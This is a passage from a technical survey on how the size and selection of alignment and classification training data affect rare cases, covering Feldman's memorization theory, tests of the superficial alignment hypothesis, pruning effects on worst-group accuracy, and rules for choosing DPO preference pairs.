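The best achievable error is the chance of missing each subpopulation, weighted by how often it comes up, times the chance of guessing wrong. For an easier problem with 5,000 subpopulations, Feldman found that this error was 1.8% with 50,000 examples and 11.3% with 10,000. By the same formula, it would be about 17% with 5,000 examples, a tenth of the original 50,000.

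A random cut can also hurt a small group more than a large one. Feldman describes a population in which one group supplies 50,000 examples and another supplies 10,000, and each group has its own 5,000 subpopulations. With the full dataset, the lowest achievable error is 1.8% for the larger group and 11.3% for the smaller one. If we keep a random tenth of the examples, the formula gives about 17% for the larger group and 32% for the smaller one, increases of 15 and 21 points.

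Experiments in image classification support this. Feldman reports that in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing the examples that a classifier had memorized significantly reduced its accuracy. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, with one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made the model much less accurate on the matching test image but had no significant effect on other test images.

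### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that a learner cannot predict a subpopulation's label well before it has seen an example from that subpopulation. In the numerical examples above, the other 49,999 labels provide no information about a new subpopulation's label. If they did, missing an example would add less error.

The theory also assumes that learning one example changes the model's predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. If the effect reaches only part of the subpopulation, ignoring the example adds correspondingly less error. The result also depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near $1/n$. If every subpopulation were either common or far rarer than that, ignoring all the singletons would add almost no error.

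These assumptions fit language less well than they fit bird photographs. Brown, Bun and colleagues (*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, 2021) extended the theory to a simplified form of text prediction. They proved that accurate models must sometimes store nearly everything about their singleton examples, including irrelevant details. Their proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language, but they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption.

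Another objection, from Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, is that work in this tradition lumps valid but unusual examples together with errors, although a model should learn the unusual examples and ignore the errors. Feldman answers that a learner should fit even a doubtful singleton as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other, though the benefit shrinks as the doubt grows. Preference labels are often doubtful, so a single preference pair about COBOL dates probably helps less than a single, clearly labeled photograph.

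### The reply from pretraining

The strongest reply to Feldman's argument is that a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about COBOL, before anyone collects preference labels. If it has already learned most of the behavior developers want, a few labels might be enough to bring that behavior out everywhere, including in cases the labels don't cover.

This view goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as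 equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a similar model trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in the training set. Of these, 20% failed and 45% were excellent. In a random sample of 50 answers, most of them to prompts with a related training example, 12% failed and 50% were excellent. The samples are too small to show whether unfamiliar prompts were harder, but the model often handled them acceptably. However, the researchers chose the 1,000 training examples for diversity and quality, so we can't infer from this result how a model trained on a random 1,000 would perform.

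Two of their other experiments are closer to the question of missing cases. The 1,000 examples included no conversations of more than one turn. The model could still hold a conversation, but 15 of its 42 replies failed. After the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained it, only 1 of 46 failed. The model also struggled with requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six examples greatly improved its answers, even for a kind of document that none of the six contained.

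Zhou and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis, since 30 conversations could not have taught the ability from scratch. The result also shows that a model can have an ability but use it unreliably until it is trained on a few examples that require it. If such examples made up one in 10,000 of the data, a random draw of 1,000 would probably include none.

### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

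An early test gave evidence against the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding and other tasks. Errors of style and format mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it rated the LIMA copy's answer higher 84.4% of the time. Some of the evidence that a few examples are enough comes from model judges like this, which may be rewarding style.

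Tests from 2025 and 2026 are more favorable to the hypothesis. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of alignment they could reproduce by changing only a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of next word. They trained that layer of the base Llama 2 model to imitate the aligned chat version. This recovered all of the improvement on tests of harmful and toxic output, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness.

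For safety, then, the change that alignment makes can be shallow, but this doesn't show that a few labels are enough to produce it, because the last layer learned from a model that had already been through full alignment. When Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's data, its average harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the aligned chat model scored 1.00. LIMA's data include only 13 examples of how to respond to harmful prompts.

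Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use the pretrained model's weights $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough to reach the target score once the pretrained model is available.

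Their results mostly support it. None of their three pretrained models could solve more than 30% of the school mathematics problems unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's accuracy to 72.2%. Reaching the highest possible score can take a far larger program. The smallest model's accuracy on the same problems stopped improving only at about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that this explains their disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues, who asked when performance stops improving, whereas a short program may be enough for a high score that is still below the maximum.

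But the score in this definition is an average over the task's inputs, so a short program that reaches it may still fail on rare ones. The program's length also leaves out the data the researchers used to find it. Some of their programs contain compressed weight changes learned from a full training set, so a short program may have required many labels.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They started from 66 values in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and trained four base models with DPO on one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs for each. They could do this for only 49 values, because six public preference datasets combined did not contain enough pairs for the other 17. A model trained on all of that data would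 therefore see little about those 17 values, even with no labels cut.

Training on one value shifted others, but the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the effect, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activations on examples of each value raised the correlation to 0.45. A developer may therefore be wrong to assume that labels on common requests will cover a rare one because the two sound alike.

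Carry-over also depends on the model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated an experiment on six models. It trained each model first on texts that connected a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or America, and then on examples that favored cream cheese. It found weak evidence that these examples brought out the broader value, and the effects of both training stages varied a lot from model to model.

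### Where each account should hold

The two accounts differ over one quantity, the chance that a model behaves well in a kind of case it has never seen in alignment training. If we call this chance $q_i$ for kind $i$, the expected share of requests that fail because their kind is missing from the labels is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n(1-q_i).$$

$q_i$ is 0.1 in Feldman's ten-label examples and close to 1 on a strong reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. In the earlier example of 1,000 rare kinds and 6,000 labels, 5.5% of requests were of a kind with no label. About 5% of all requests would fail for this reason if $q_i$ were 0.1, and about 0.5% if it were 0.9. LIMA's conversations fall in between, since about 64% of replies were acceptable before the model was fine-tuned on any conversations.

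$q_i$ need not be the same for every kind of case. It should be high where the right behavior follows from general knowledge. A model that has read COBOL manuals, and has learned from Python questions that people prefer code that runs, can probably use both to write working COBOL. InstructGPT's partial success with languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data is consistent with this.

It should be low where somebody has decided what the right behavior is. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to answer questions about transfers of up to $5,000 and pass larger ones to a member of staff. Neither the pretraining text nor a label about mortgages gives that threshold. The same goes for a hospital's way of writing dates, or the point at which a company wants its model to stop giving advice about medication. Here the model is in much the same position as Feldman's learner and has to see an example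 or be told the rule.

This is compatible with the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found. Stating a yes-or-no rule that could equally well have gone either way takes one bit, so 500 such rules need only 500 bits, far fewer than the 4,358 in the mathematics program. But a random subset may contain no example of a given rule, and then the bit for that rule has to come from somewhere else.

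The distinction between general knowledge and arbitrary rules is an inference from the two theories. None of the experiments above removed all examples of an arbitrary rule and checked whether the model still followed it. To test the distinction, a researcher could add two equally rare kinds of request to a preference dataset and train on smaller and smaller random subsets. The right answer would follow from general knowledge for one kind and from an invented rule for the other. If the distinction is right, the model should begin to fail on the invented rule at about the subset size where its examples run out, and continue to do well on the other kind of request.

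## What pruning and coreset selection do to the worst-served group

Unlike random selection, a selection rule changes the share of each kind of case in the data, so it can remove rare cases faster or keep more of them. The best-controlled measurements of this effect come from image and text classifiers, whose test examples have known classes and often known groups. Researchers can therefore measure worst-group accuracy directly and compare it with the average.

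### Scores and policies

Most pruning methods give every training example a score, usually meant to measure difficulty, and then apply a policy for which scores to keep. The best-studied score is EL2N. A researcher trains a model on the full dataset for a fraction of the normal training time, and then computes for each example

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ lists the probabilities the model gives to the classes, and $y$ has a 1 for the labeled class and a 0 for every other class. If a two-class model gives the labeled class a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.14. If it gives that class 0.1, the score is 1.27. The highest scores go to examples that the model gets confidently wrong, either because they are unusual or because their labels are wrong. A related score, GraNd, measures how strongly an example would change the model's parameters.

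The forgetting score counts how often the model goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong. Uncertainty scores measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. A variant, Dynamic Uncertainty, measures how much the probability of the labeled class fluctuates during training.

Sorscher and colleagues introduced self-supervised pruning in 2022. It scores examples by distance and needs no labels. A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. An example's score is the distance from its embedding to the nearest cluster center.

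The usual policy is to keep the hardest examples, on the theory that easy ones are redundant. Sorscher and colleagues found that this can backfire when the subset is very small, and proposed keeping the easiest examples in that case. Other policies are to keep the examples closest to the median score, or to take a stratified sample by dividing the range of scores into bins and drawing at random from each.

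Different scores can rate different examples as hard. In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) compared ways of pruning data for fine-tuning language models and found that algorithms meant to keep difficult examples could choose very different ones. Some favored examples that the model already classified correctly by a wide margin. The choice depended more on the information a method used about each example, such as its embedding or its loss during training, than on the selection algorithm. A result for EL2N may therefore not hold for another difficulty score.

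### How a method can drop whole classes

Vysogorets and colleagues tested five pruning methods and random pruning on image datasets, with three training runs per setting. One dataset, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes of small photographs, with 500 training images per class. Dynamic Uncertainty, which did very well on average there but very badly on its worst class, removed some classes entirely when the researchers kept 10% of the images. When few images were kept, it tended to prune the classes on which the full-data model was least accurate most heavily.

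Average accuracy barely changes when a model gets worse on a hard class, because that class has little accuracy to lose. The full-data model correctly classified 35.8% of the test images in its worst class, so if accuracy on that class fell to zero, the average over 100 equally common classes would drop by only 0.36 points.

### An example with two classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple example to show how the balance between classes affects the errors. Each item has one measurement, $x$. In the easy class, $x$ follows a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. In the hard class, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. The classes are equally common, and a classifier predicts the hard class whenever $x$ is above a threshold $t$. The error rates are

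$$R_{\text{easy}}(t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-t}{0.5}\right),\qquad R_{\text{hard}}(t)=\Phi(t-1),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The average error is lowest at a threshold of about −0.17, where the classifier gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong, or 8.5% on average. Lowering the threshold to −1/3 makes the error 9.1% in both classes. This reduces the hard class's error by 3 points and raises the average error by about 0.6 points. No other threshold gives a lower worst-class error, because moving it either way from −1/3 raises the error of one class.

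Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it finds the first threshold. A developer can get the second by changing the proportions of the training data. The threshold with the lowest average error moves to −1/3 when the class sizes are in the same ratio as the standard deviations, with one easy example for every two hard ones. To halve a dataset with 200 examples of each class, the developer would keep about 67 easy and 133 hard examples, chosen at random within each class.

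It matters that the examples kept from each class are chosen at random. The researchers also analyzed a version of self-supervised pruning that discards the examples closest to their class mean. By their formulas, halving this dataset removes every example within about 0.46 of either mean. That leaves 36% of the easy class and 64% of the hard class, which is close to the ideal ratio. Yet the best threshold stays at −0.17, because every discarded example was far enough from the threshold to be on the correct side of it, and removing those examples doesn't change the number of mistakes at any nearby threshold. If the developer instead keeps a random 36% of the easy class and 64% of the hard class, some examples near the threshold are removed too, and the class errors become about 8.3% and 9.5%.

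### Quotas for each class

Real datasets don't come with known bell curves, so Vysogorets and colleagues use each class's error rate in place of its standard deviation. Their method, DRoP, works as follows:

1. Train a preliminary model on the full dataset.
2. Measure its accuracy $r_k$ on held-out examples of each class $k$.
3. To keep a share $d$ of the data, set the share kept from class $k$ to $d_k=d\,(1-r_k)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average error rate, weighted by class size.
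4. If any $d_k$ is above 1, keep that whole class and divide the surplus among the other classes in proportion to their error rates.
5. Draw each class's quota at random.

Suppose three classes have 1,000 examples each and error rates of 10%, 20% and 70%, and the aim is to keep 1,500 examples. The formula gives quotas of 150, 300 and 1,050. The third class has only 1,000 examples, so the method keeps them all and divides the surplus of 50 between the other two, which end up with 167 and 333.

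These are the results for half of CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 70.0 | 35.8 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 30.1 |
| Hardest half by GraNd | 58.5 | 31.7 |
| Hardest half by forgetting | 65.2 | 34.0 |
| DRoP half | 63.7 | 45.3 |

Having fewer labels lowered accuracy on the worst class by 5.7 points, but DRoP's quotas raised it by 15.2, leaving it 9.5 points higher than with the full dataset. Average accuracy was 6.3 points lower than with the full dataset. Training on a random half of the data accounted for 5.2 points of that drop, and the quotas accounted for the other 1.1.

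The worst-class figures are noisy because the final test had only about 50 images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and the researchers set aside half of the test set to measure class accuracy. But the pattern held on other datasets. With half of TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, worst-class accuracy was 10.0% for random selection and 20.0% for DRoP, compared with 17.8% for the full dataset.

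The quotas account for only part of the gain. With 30% of CIFAR-100 and the same DRoP quotas, worst-class accuracy was 34.3% when images were chosen at random within each class and 15.0% when the hardest images were chosen by GraNd score. Average accuracy was also lower with GraNd, at 35.5% compared with 57.2%.

### When light pruning helps weak classes

Pruning by difficulty can also help weak classes without quotas. In *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (2023), Pote, Adnan and colleagues studied EL2N pruning that kept 80% to 90% of the data. Vysogorets and colleagues report that the classes with low accuracy did better after this pruning than with the full dataset.

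The example with two bell curves would not predict this, because discarding the easiest items there did not move the threshold. But a neural network's boundary is much more flexible, and easy examples still have some influence on it during training. If most easy examples come from easy classes, removing them could give the weak classes more influence on training.

Vysogorets and colleagues' own results at 80% are mixed. On CIFAR-100, keeping the images that GraNd ranked hardest raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 39.0%, while using the forgetting score lowered it to 33.3%. On TinyImageNet, both methods lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Light pruning by difficulty therefore seems able to help weak classes, but not reliably.

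### Groups that cut across the labels

Every training example in a classifier's dataset has a class label, but the groups within a class may not be labeled. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ten datasets where such groups matter because of a spurious correlation, in which some feature usually accompanies the right label without determining it. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model that relies mostly on the background will have high average accuracy but fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The smallest of the four combinations of bird type and background has 56 of about 4,800 training images.

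The researchers combined five scores (EL2N, forgetting, uncertainty and two distance scores) with five selection policies (hardest, easiest, median, stratified and random), and kept the classes as balanced as the data allowed. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses, for four of the datasets after training on 40% of the examples, selected using EL2N scores.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Stratified | Easiest |
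|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 58.2 (96.6) | 74.6 (98.0) | 73.1 (97.3) | 30.2 (95.2) |
| CelebA hair color (images) | 58.9 (93.4) | 38.3 (94.9) | 47.8 (95.1) | 79.0 (88.0) |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4 (88.8) | 63.0 (84.3) | 51.7 (91.8) | 43.2 (68.1) |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5 (78.8) | 46.0 (61.5) | 65.6 (74.7) | 46.0 (78.1) |

On Waterbirds, keeping the easiest images instead of a random subset lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points and worst-group accuracy by 28 points. Keeping the hardest images improved both.

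In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or neutral, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a gender or a religion. Keeping the hardest examples gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than random selection. Keeping the easiest did worse still, but average accuracy fell by more than 20 points, so any ordinary test would have shown the problem. The stratified subset would mislead a developer, because its average accuracy was 3 points higher than the random subset's while its worst-group accuracy was almost 26 points lower.

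Dharmasiri and colleagues call a result catastrophic if the average is at least 10 points below that of random selection. Of the 40 combinations of dataset and policy they tried with EL2N at this size, only four met that threshold: the easiest examples on CivilComments, the hardest on MultiNLI, and the easiest and median examples on one dataset of car photographs. In the other cases where the worst group did worse, the average was a much weaker sign of the harm.

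At 40%, keeping the hardest examples by EL2N beat random selection on worst-group accuracy on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Two of the three losses were on CivilComments and MultiNLI, the only text datasets in the study. Keeping the easiest examples lost to random selection on every dataset except CelebA.

### A repeated test on Waterbirds

Dharmasiri and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, ran similar experiments three times each. When they trained on 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% with the hardest images, 75.5% with random ones and 35.6% with the easiest. The order matches the earlier study, but their random baseline is 17 points higher, probably because they trained the model differently.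 This difference is about as large as the earlier study's gain from keeping the hardest images, so worst-group figures are only comparable within one training setup.

Fazla and Hashemi also trained on the full dataset, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%. By comparing against this result, we can tell how much accuracy is lost because there are fewer labels and how much is lost because of the selection rule. In the table, a negative loss is a gain.

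| Share kept | Loss from fewer labels | Further loss from keeping the easiest | Further loss from keeping the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 50.9 | −1.6 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 39.9 | −9.8 |
| 10% | 19.0 | 22.3 | −26.0 |

The loss from having fewer labels grows as the subset shrinks, but keeping the easiest images did the most damage when the researchers discarded the fewest. Only 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background, and most of these are probably among the hardest 20%, so dropping that 20% removes most of what the model could learn about them. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8%.

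### Why difficulty scores pick out minority groups

Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and a background is simpler than a bird. Fazla and Hashemi analyzed a simplified network in which the background has strength $\beta_s$, the bird has strength $\beta_c$, and a share $\alpha$ of the images have the usual background. They proved that if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c,$$

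then early in training the expected loss is below $\log 2$, the loss of a coin flip, for every image with the usual background and above it for every other image. How clearly the bird is visible makes no difference to this. On Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the condition holds whenever the background is more than about 11% stronger than the bird.

The argument applies to EL2N and any other score that rises with the loss. In this situation, such a score mainly reflects the background, so an ordinary bird in an unusual place may get a higher score than a strange bird in the usual place.

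Distance scores depend less on what the model has learned about the labels. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that on several of the more realistic datasets, these scores were barely better than chance at identifying minority examples. With 40% of CivilComments, the four policies based on distance to a cluster center gave worst-group accuracies between 70% and 79%, close to random selection's 77%. Such policies can still lower worst-group accuracy where the groups look very different. On Waterbirds, keeping the images nearest the cluster centers gave 37.1%, compared with 58.2% for random selection.

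### Very small subsets

Keeping only the most difficult examples often fails when the subset is small, which is where it should help neglected groups most if difficult examples often come from them. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on 10% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.5% with the hardest images and 40.5% with random ones. With 5%, it was 31.9% with the hardest images and 44.7% with random ones, and average accuracy with the hardest images fell to 85.2%.

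Image classification without designated groups shows a similar collapse. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) used EL2N scores from very early in training to select the hardest 5% of CIFAR-10. The model trained on this subset reached 15% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The worst of 30 random subsets of the same size gave 55.5%. Computing the scores later in training helped, but EL2N still trailed random selection by at least 26 points. When the researchers kept more than half of the data, the choice of method made little difference.

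One reason for the collapse is that the hardest examples include mislabeled ones. If 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong and all of those examples are among the hardest, they make up 4% of the hardest half but 40% of the hardest 5%. The remaining hard examples may also be too unusual to teach the model what a typical case looks like. This might explain why training on the hardest 10% of CivilComments gave an average accuracy of only 10.0%. The dataset has two classes, so a model that scores this low must have learned roughly the opposite of the usual pattern.

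Dharmasiri and colleagues tried skipping the hardest 3% of examples and keeping the next hardest. This improved worst-group accuracy on the smallest subsets of Waterbirds, where keeping the very hardest had failed. Keeping the easiest examples, as Sorscher and colleagues proposed for small subsets, preserves average accuracy better than worst-group accuracy. Training on the easiest 5% of Waterbirds images gave almost the same average accuracy as training on a random 5% (94.8% versus 95.3%), but much lower worst-group accuracy (24.8% versus 44.7%).

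### Balanced groups and the choice within them

An obvious remedy is to keep equal numbers of examples from every group, which can work very well when the groups are labeled. Training on a random 5% of Waterbirds that was as balanced as possible gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, twice that of an ordinary random subset.

But two subsets with the same number of examples from each group can give very different results. Dharmasiri and colleagues held those numbers constant for Waterbirds and one of the car datasets, and chose the hardest, the easiest or random examples within each group. Worst-group accuracy with the hardest examples was similar to or lower than with random ones, which agrees with what Vysogorets and colleagues found when they combined GraNd with DRoP's quotas. Balance also helped less on text. With 40% of the data, the balanced subsets scored 5 points lower than ordinary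 random ones on CivilComments and 3 points lower on MultiNLI, although they did better on both with 5%.

Some pruning methods are designed to improve accuracy on the weakest group. Fazla and Hashemi trained one model to learn the shortcut, in this case the image background, and a second to learn what the first had missed. This gave each image separate scores for its background and its bird. They used these scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds dataset and reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% without group labels, though average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

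There is also some evidence from text. Zayed et al. (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, started with three text datasets augmented with altered copies of the examples, a standard way to reduce bias. By choosing which originals and copies to keep, they made classifiers fairer than the full augmented datasets did, with at most half of the examples. Bankes et al. (2023), in *REDUCR*, prioritized the classes that needed it when reducing the data, and preserved worst-class accuracy on image and text tasks. Pruning can therefore help weak groups when the selection rule takes them into account, but these results don't show that a rule designed for average accuracy will.

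### What carries over to preference data

The classifiers in these experiments are small. The CIFAR-100 model in the table above has about 20 million parameters, and the researchers trained it from scratch, so it had no information about a class that pruning had removed. A language model would probably still have learned something in pretraining about a topic that is missing from its preference data. Size may help too. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, a network with 125 million parameters had a worst-class accuracy almost 10 points higher than the smaller one. But pretraining did not prevent the failures on Waterbirds or CivilComments, where the researchers started from models pretrained on a large image collection or on books and Wikipedia.

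Class quotas have no direct equivalent for preference pairs, because preference labels don't sort prompts into classes. A developer would have to define groups by topic, user or type of risk, then measure how well a preliminary model does on each.

A difficult image in Waterbirds is usually a correctly labeled bird in an unusual place, and a model should learn from it. A difficult preference pair may instead reflect an annotator's mistake, two equally good answers, or the considered view of a minority. CivilComments may be the closest parallel among these datasets, because whether a comment is toxic is also a matter of judgment. On that dataset, keeping the hardest examples did worse than random selection even at 40%.

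The scores carry over to preference data almost unchanged. If a model trained with DPO gives a pair's label the probability $p$, the pair's EL2N score is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$ and its DPO loss is $-\log p$. Both rise as $p$ falls, so for a given model they rank pairs in the same order. Fazla and Hashemi's argument could therefore apply to preference data that contain a shortcut. Suppose annotators usually prefer the longer response. A model that learns this first will have a high loss on pairs where annotators preferred the shorter response, and a rule that discards difficult pairs will tend to discard the preferences of users who want brief answers.

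How serious this would be depends on how often the shortcut predicts the preferred response. If the longer response won 95% of the time, the length signal would need to be only slightly stronger than the content signal for the condition above to hold. If it won 60% of the time, the length signal would need to be five times as strong as the content signal. Gao and colleagues got their best averages by keeping the easiest 64% to 81% of preference pairs, and on Waterbirds, keeping the easiest 80% lowered the worst group's accuracy by about 50 points. Whether preference data would show a similar loss depends on which pairs such rules discard.

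## How rules for selecting preference pairs choose, and what they discard

Most rules for selecting preference pairs depend on a reward gap, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Some rules take both scores from an outside reward model. Others use a model trained with DPO, where the gap is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' shifts:

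$$\Delta=\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\,].$$

The gap is large and positive when the scoring model clearly favors the response the annotator preferred, close to zero when the model barely separates the two, and negative when it favors the other one. A pair's DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, so for any one model, the pairs with the lowest gaps have the highest loss.

Published rules keep different parts of this ranking, and the choice of rule can matter a lot for a rare kind of request. Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs, 60 of them about COBOL, and the gaps follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the scoring model is weak on COBOL, so its gaps for those pairs average one standard deviation lower. The table shows how many COBOL pairs each rule would keep.

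| Pairs kept | Size of subset | COBOL pairs left by the rule | COBOL pairs in a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth of gaps | 6,000 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Smallest tenth of gaps | 6,000 | 23 | 6 |
| Largest half | 30,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Middle half | 30,000 | 20 | 30 |

Keeping the half of pairs with the largest gaps leaves a third as many COBOL pairs as random selection would. Keeping the top tenth leaves about a ninth as many, with an even chance that none remain. Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps leaves more COBOL pairs than random selection would, but it also keeps wrongly labeled pairs, which tend to have negative gaps.

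### Selective DPO: leaving out the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues call their method Selective DPO. They split the dataset in half at random, train a reference model on each half with DPO, and use each model to compute the loss on the half it has not seen. They do this three times, training six reference models in total, and average each pair's three losses to get its validation loss. Scoring only unseen pairs matters because a model can memorize a wrong label during training, which would give that pair a low loss. The ranking by validation loss closely matched the order in which models learn the pairs, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for four models.

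On UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest 50% of pairs and trained on them from easiest to hardest. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, was 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO on the full dataset. For Llama-3-8B, it was 24.9% compared with 18.2%. Mistral-7B's raw win rate rose more, from 12.5% to 28.9%, and the researchers acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses. Their benchmark comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random half of the pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the selection rule and how much from training on fewer pairs.

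To test whether the hard pairs were simply mislabeled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, and trained Mistral-7B again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This shows that the labels were not mostly wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% of the labels were wrong, flipping all of them would make 70% wrong. In a more targeted test on UltraFeedback, flipping only the labels that disagreed with an outside reward model raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into the sorted data prevented the drop in performance.

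Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed what the model can learn. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% to 81% as the model grew, which supports this conclusion. A pair too hard for a small model may therefore be useful to a larger one, but a subset chosen for the small model would leave it out.

### What Selective DPO discards

Response length and outside reward scores only weakly predict which pairs are hard. In UltraFeedback, the hard pairs tended to have longer responses and outside reward scores that conflicted more strongly with their labels, but the distributions for easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily. Gao and colleagues therefore also printed nine pairs from the Argilla dataset, three at each of three difficulty levels.

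In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response uses a babyish voice full of giggles, so a model can learn the right choice from style alone. The three pairs near the 60% mark, where performance began to decline, have correct labels but require particular skills. One requires adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit number, another making a logical inference, and the third translating from Japanese into Filipino. A model might lose the ability to handle a rare request like this translation without its developer noticing.

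Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabeled. In one, the label favors a gushing, childish answer to a question about World Cup tickets over the correct answer, "Yes." This reverses the pattern in the easiest pairs, and a model that has learned that pattern will have a high loss on any pair that goes against it. The label may well be a mistake, but a user who wanted a playful answer would have produced the same label, and the validation loss doesn't distinguish the two cases. Nine examples are too few to show how common either case is.

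The researchers also tested general abilities after training on UltraFeedback, and the largest loss was in school mathematics:

| Mistral-7B model | Mathematics score | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.7 | 60.3 |
| DPO on the full dataset | 30.4 | 60.5 |
| Selective DPO, easiest 50% | 14.5 | 58.4 |
| Selective DPO, easiest 60% | 28.6 | 62.1 |

Training with DPO on the full dataset lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Training on only the easiest half lowered it by another 16 points, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12 points higher than with the full dataset. Adding the next 10% of pairs restored almost all of those 16 points, which suggests that a small change in the cutoff can determine whether the model keeps a skill.

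Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the loss: mathematical pairs are often difficult, so the rule discards them, and the test requires the final number in a fixed format, but the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style. They don't say how much each contributed. The loss was much smaller in other models. Selective DPO scored lower in mathematics than full-data DPO by 6 points for Llama-3-8B, 2 for Qwen-2.5-7B and less than 1 for Gemma-2-9B.

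### Keeping the clearest preferences

Deng and colleagues also favor large gaps, but they combine two kinds of score. One gap comes from an outside reward model, and the other is the implicit gap from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each gap into a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ or $p_2$, by placing it on a scale between a lower and an upper limit. They then combine the two:

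$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

The rule keeps the pairs with the highest combined values. If both probabilities are 0.9, the combined value is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.2, it falls to 0.69, so one doubtful score can be enough to exclude a pair.

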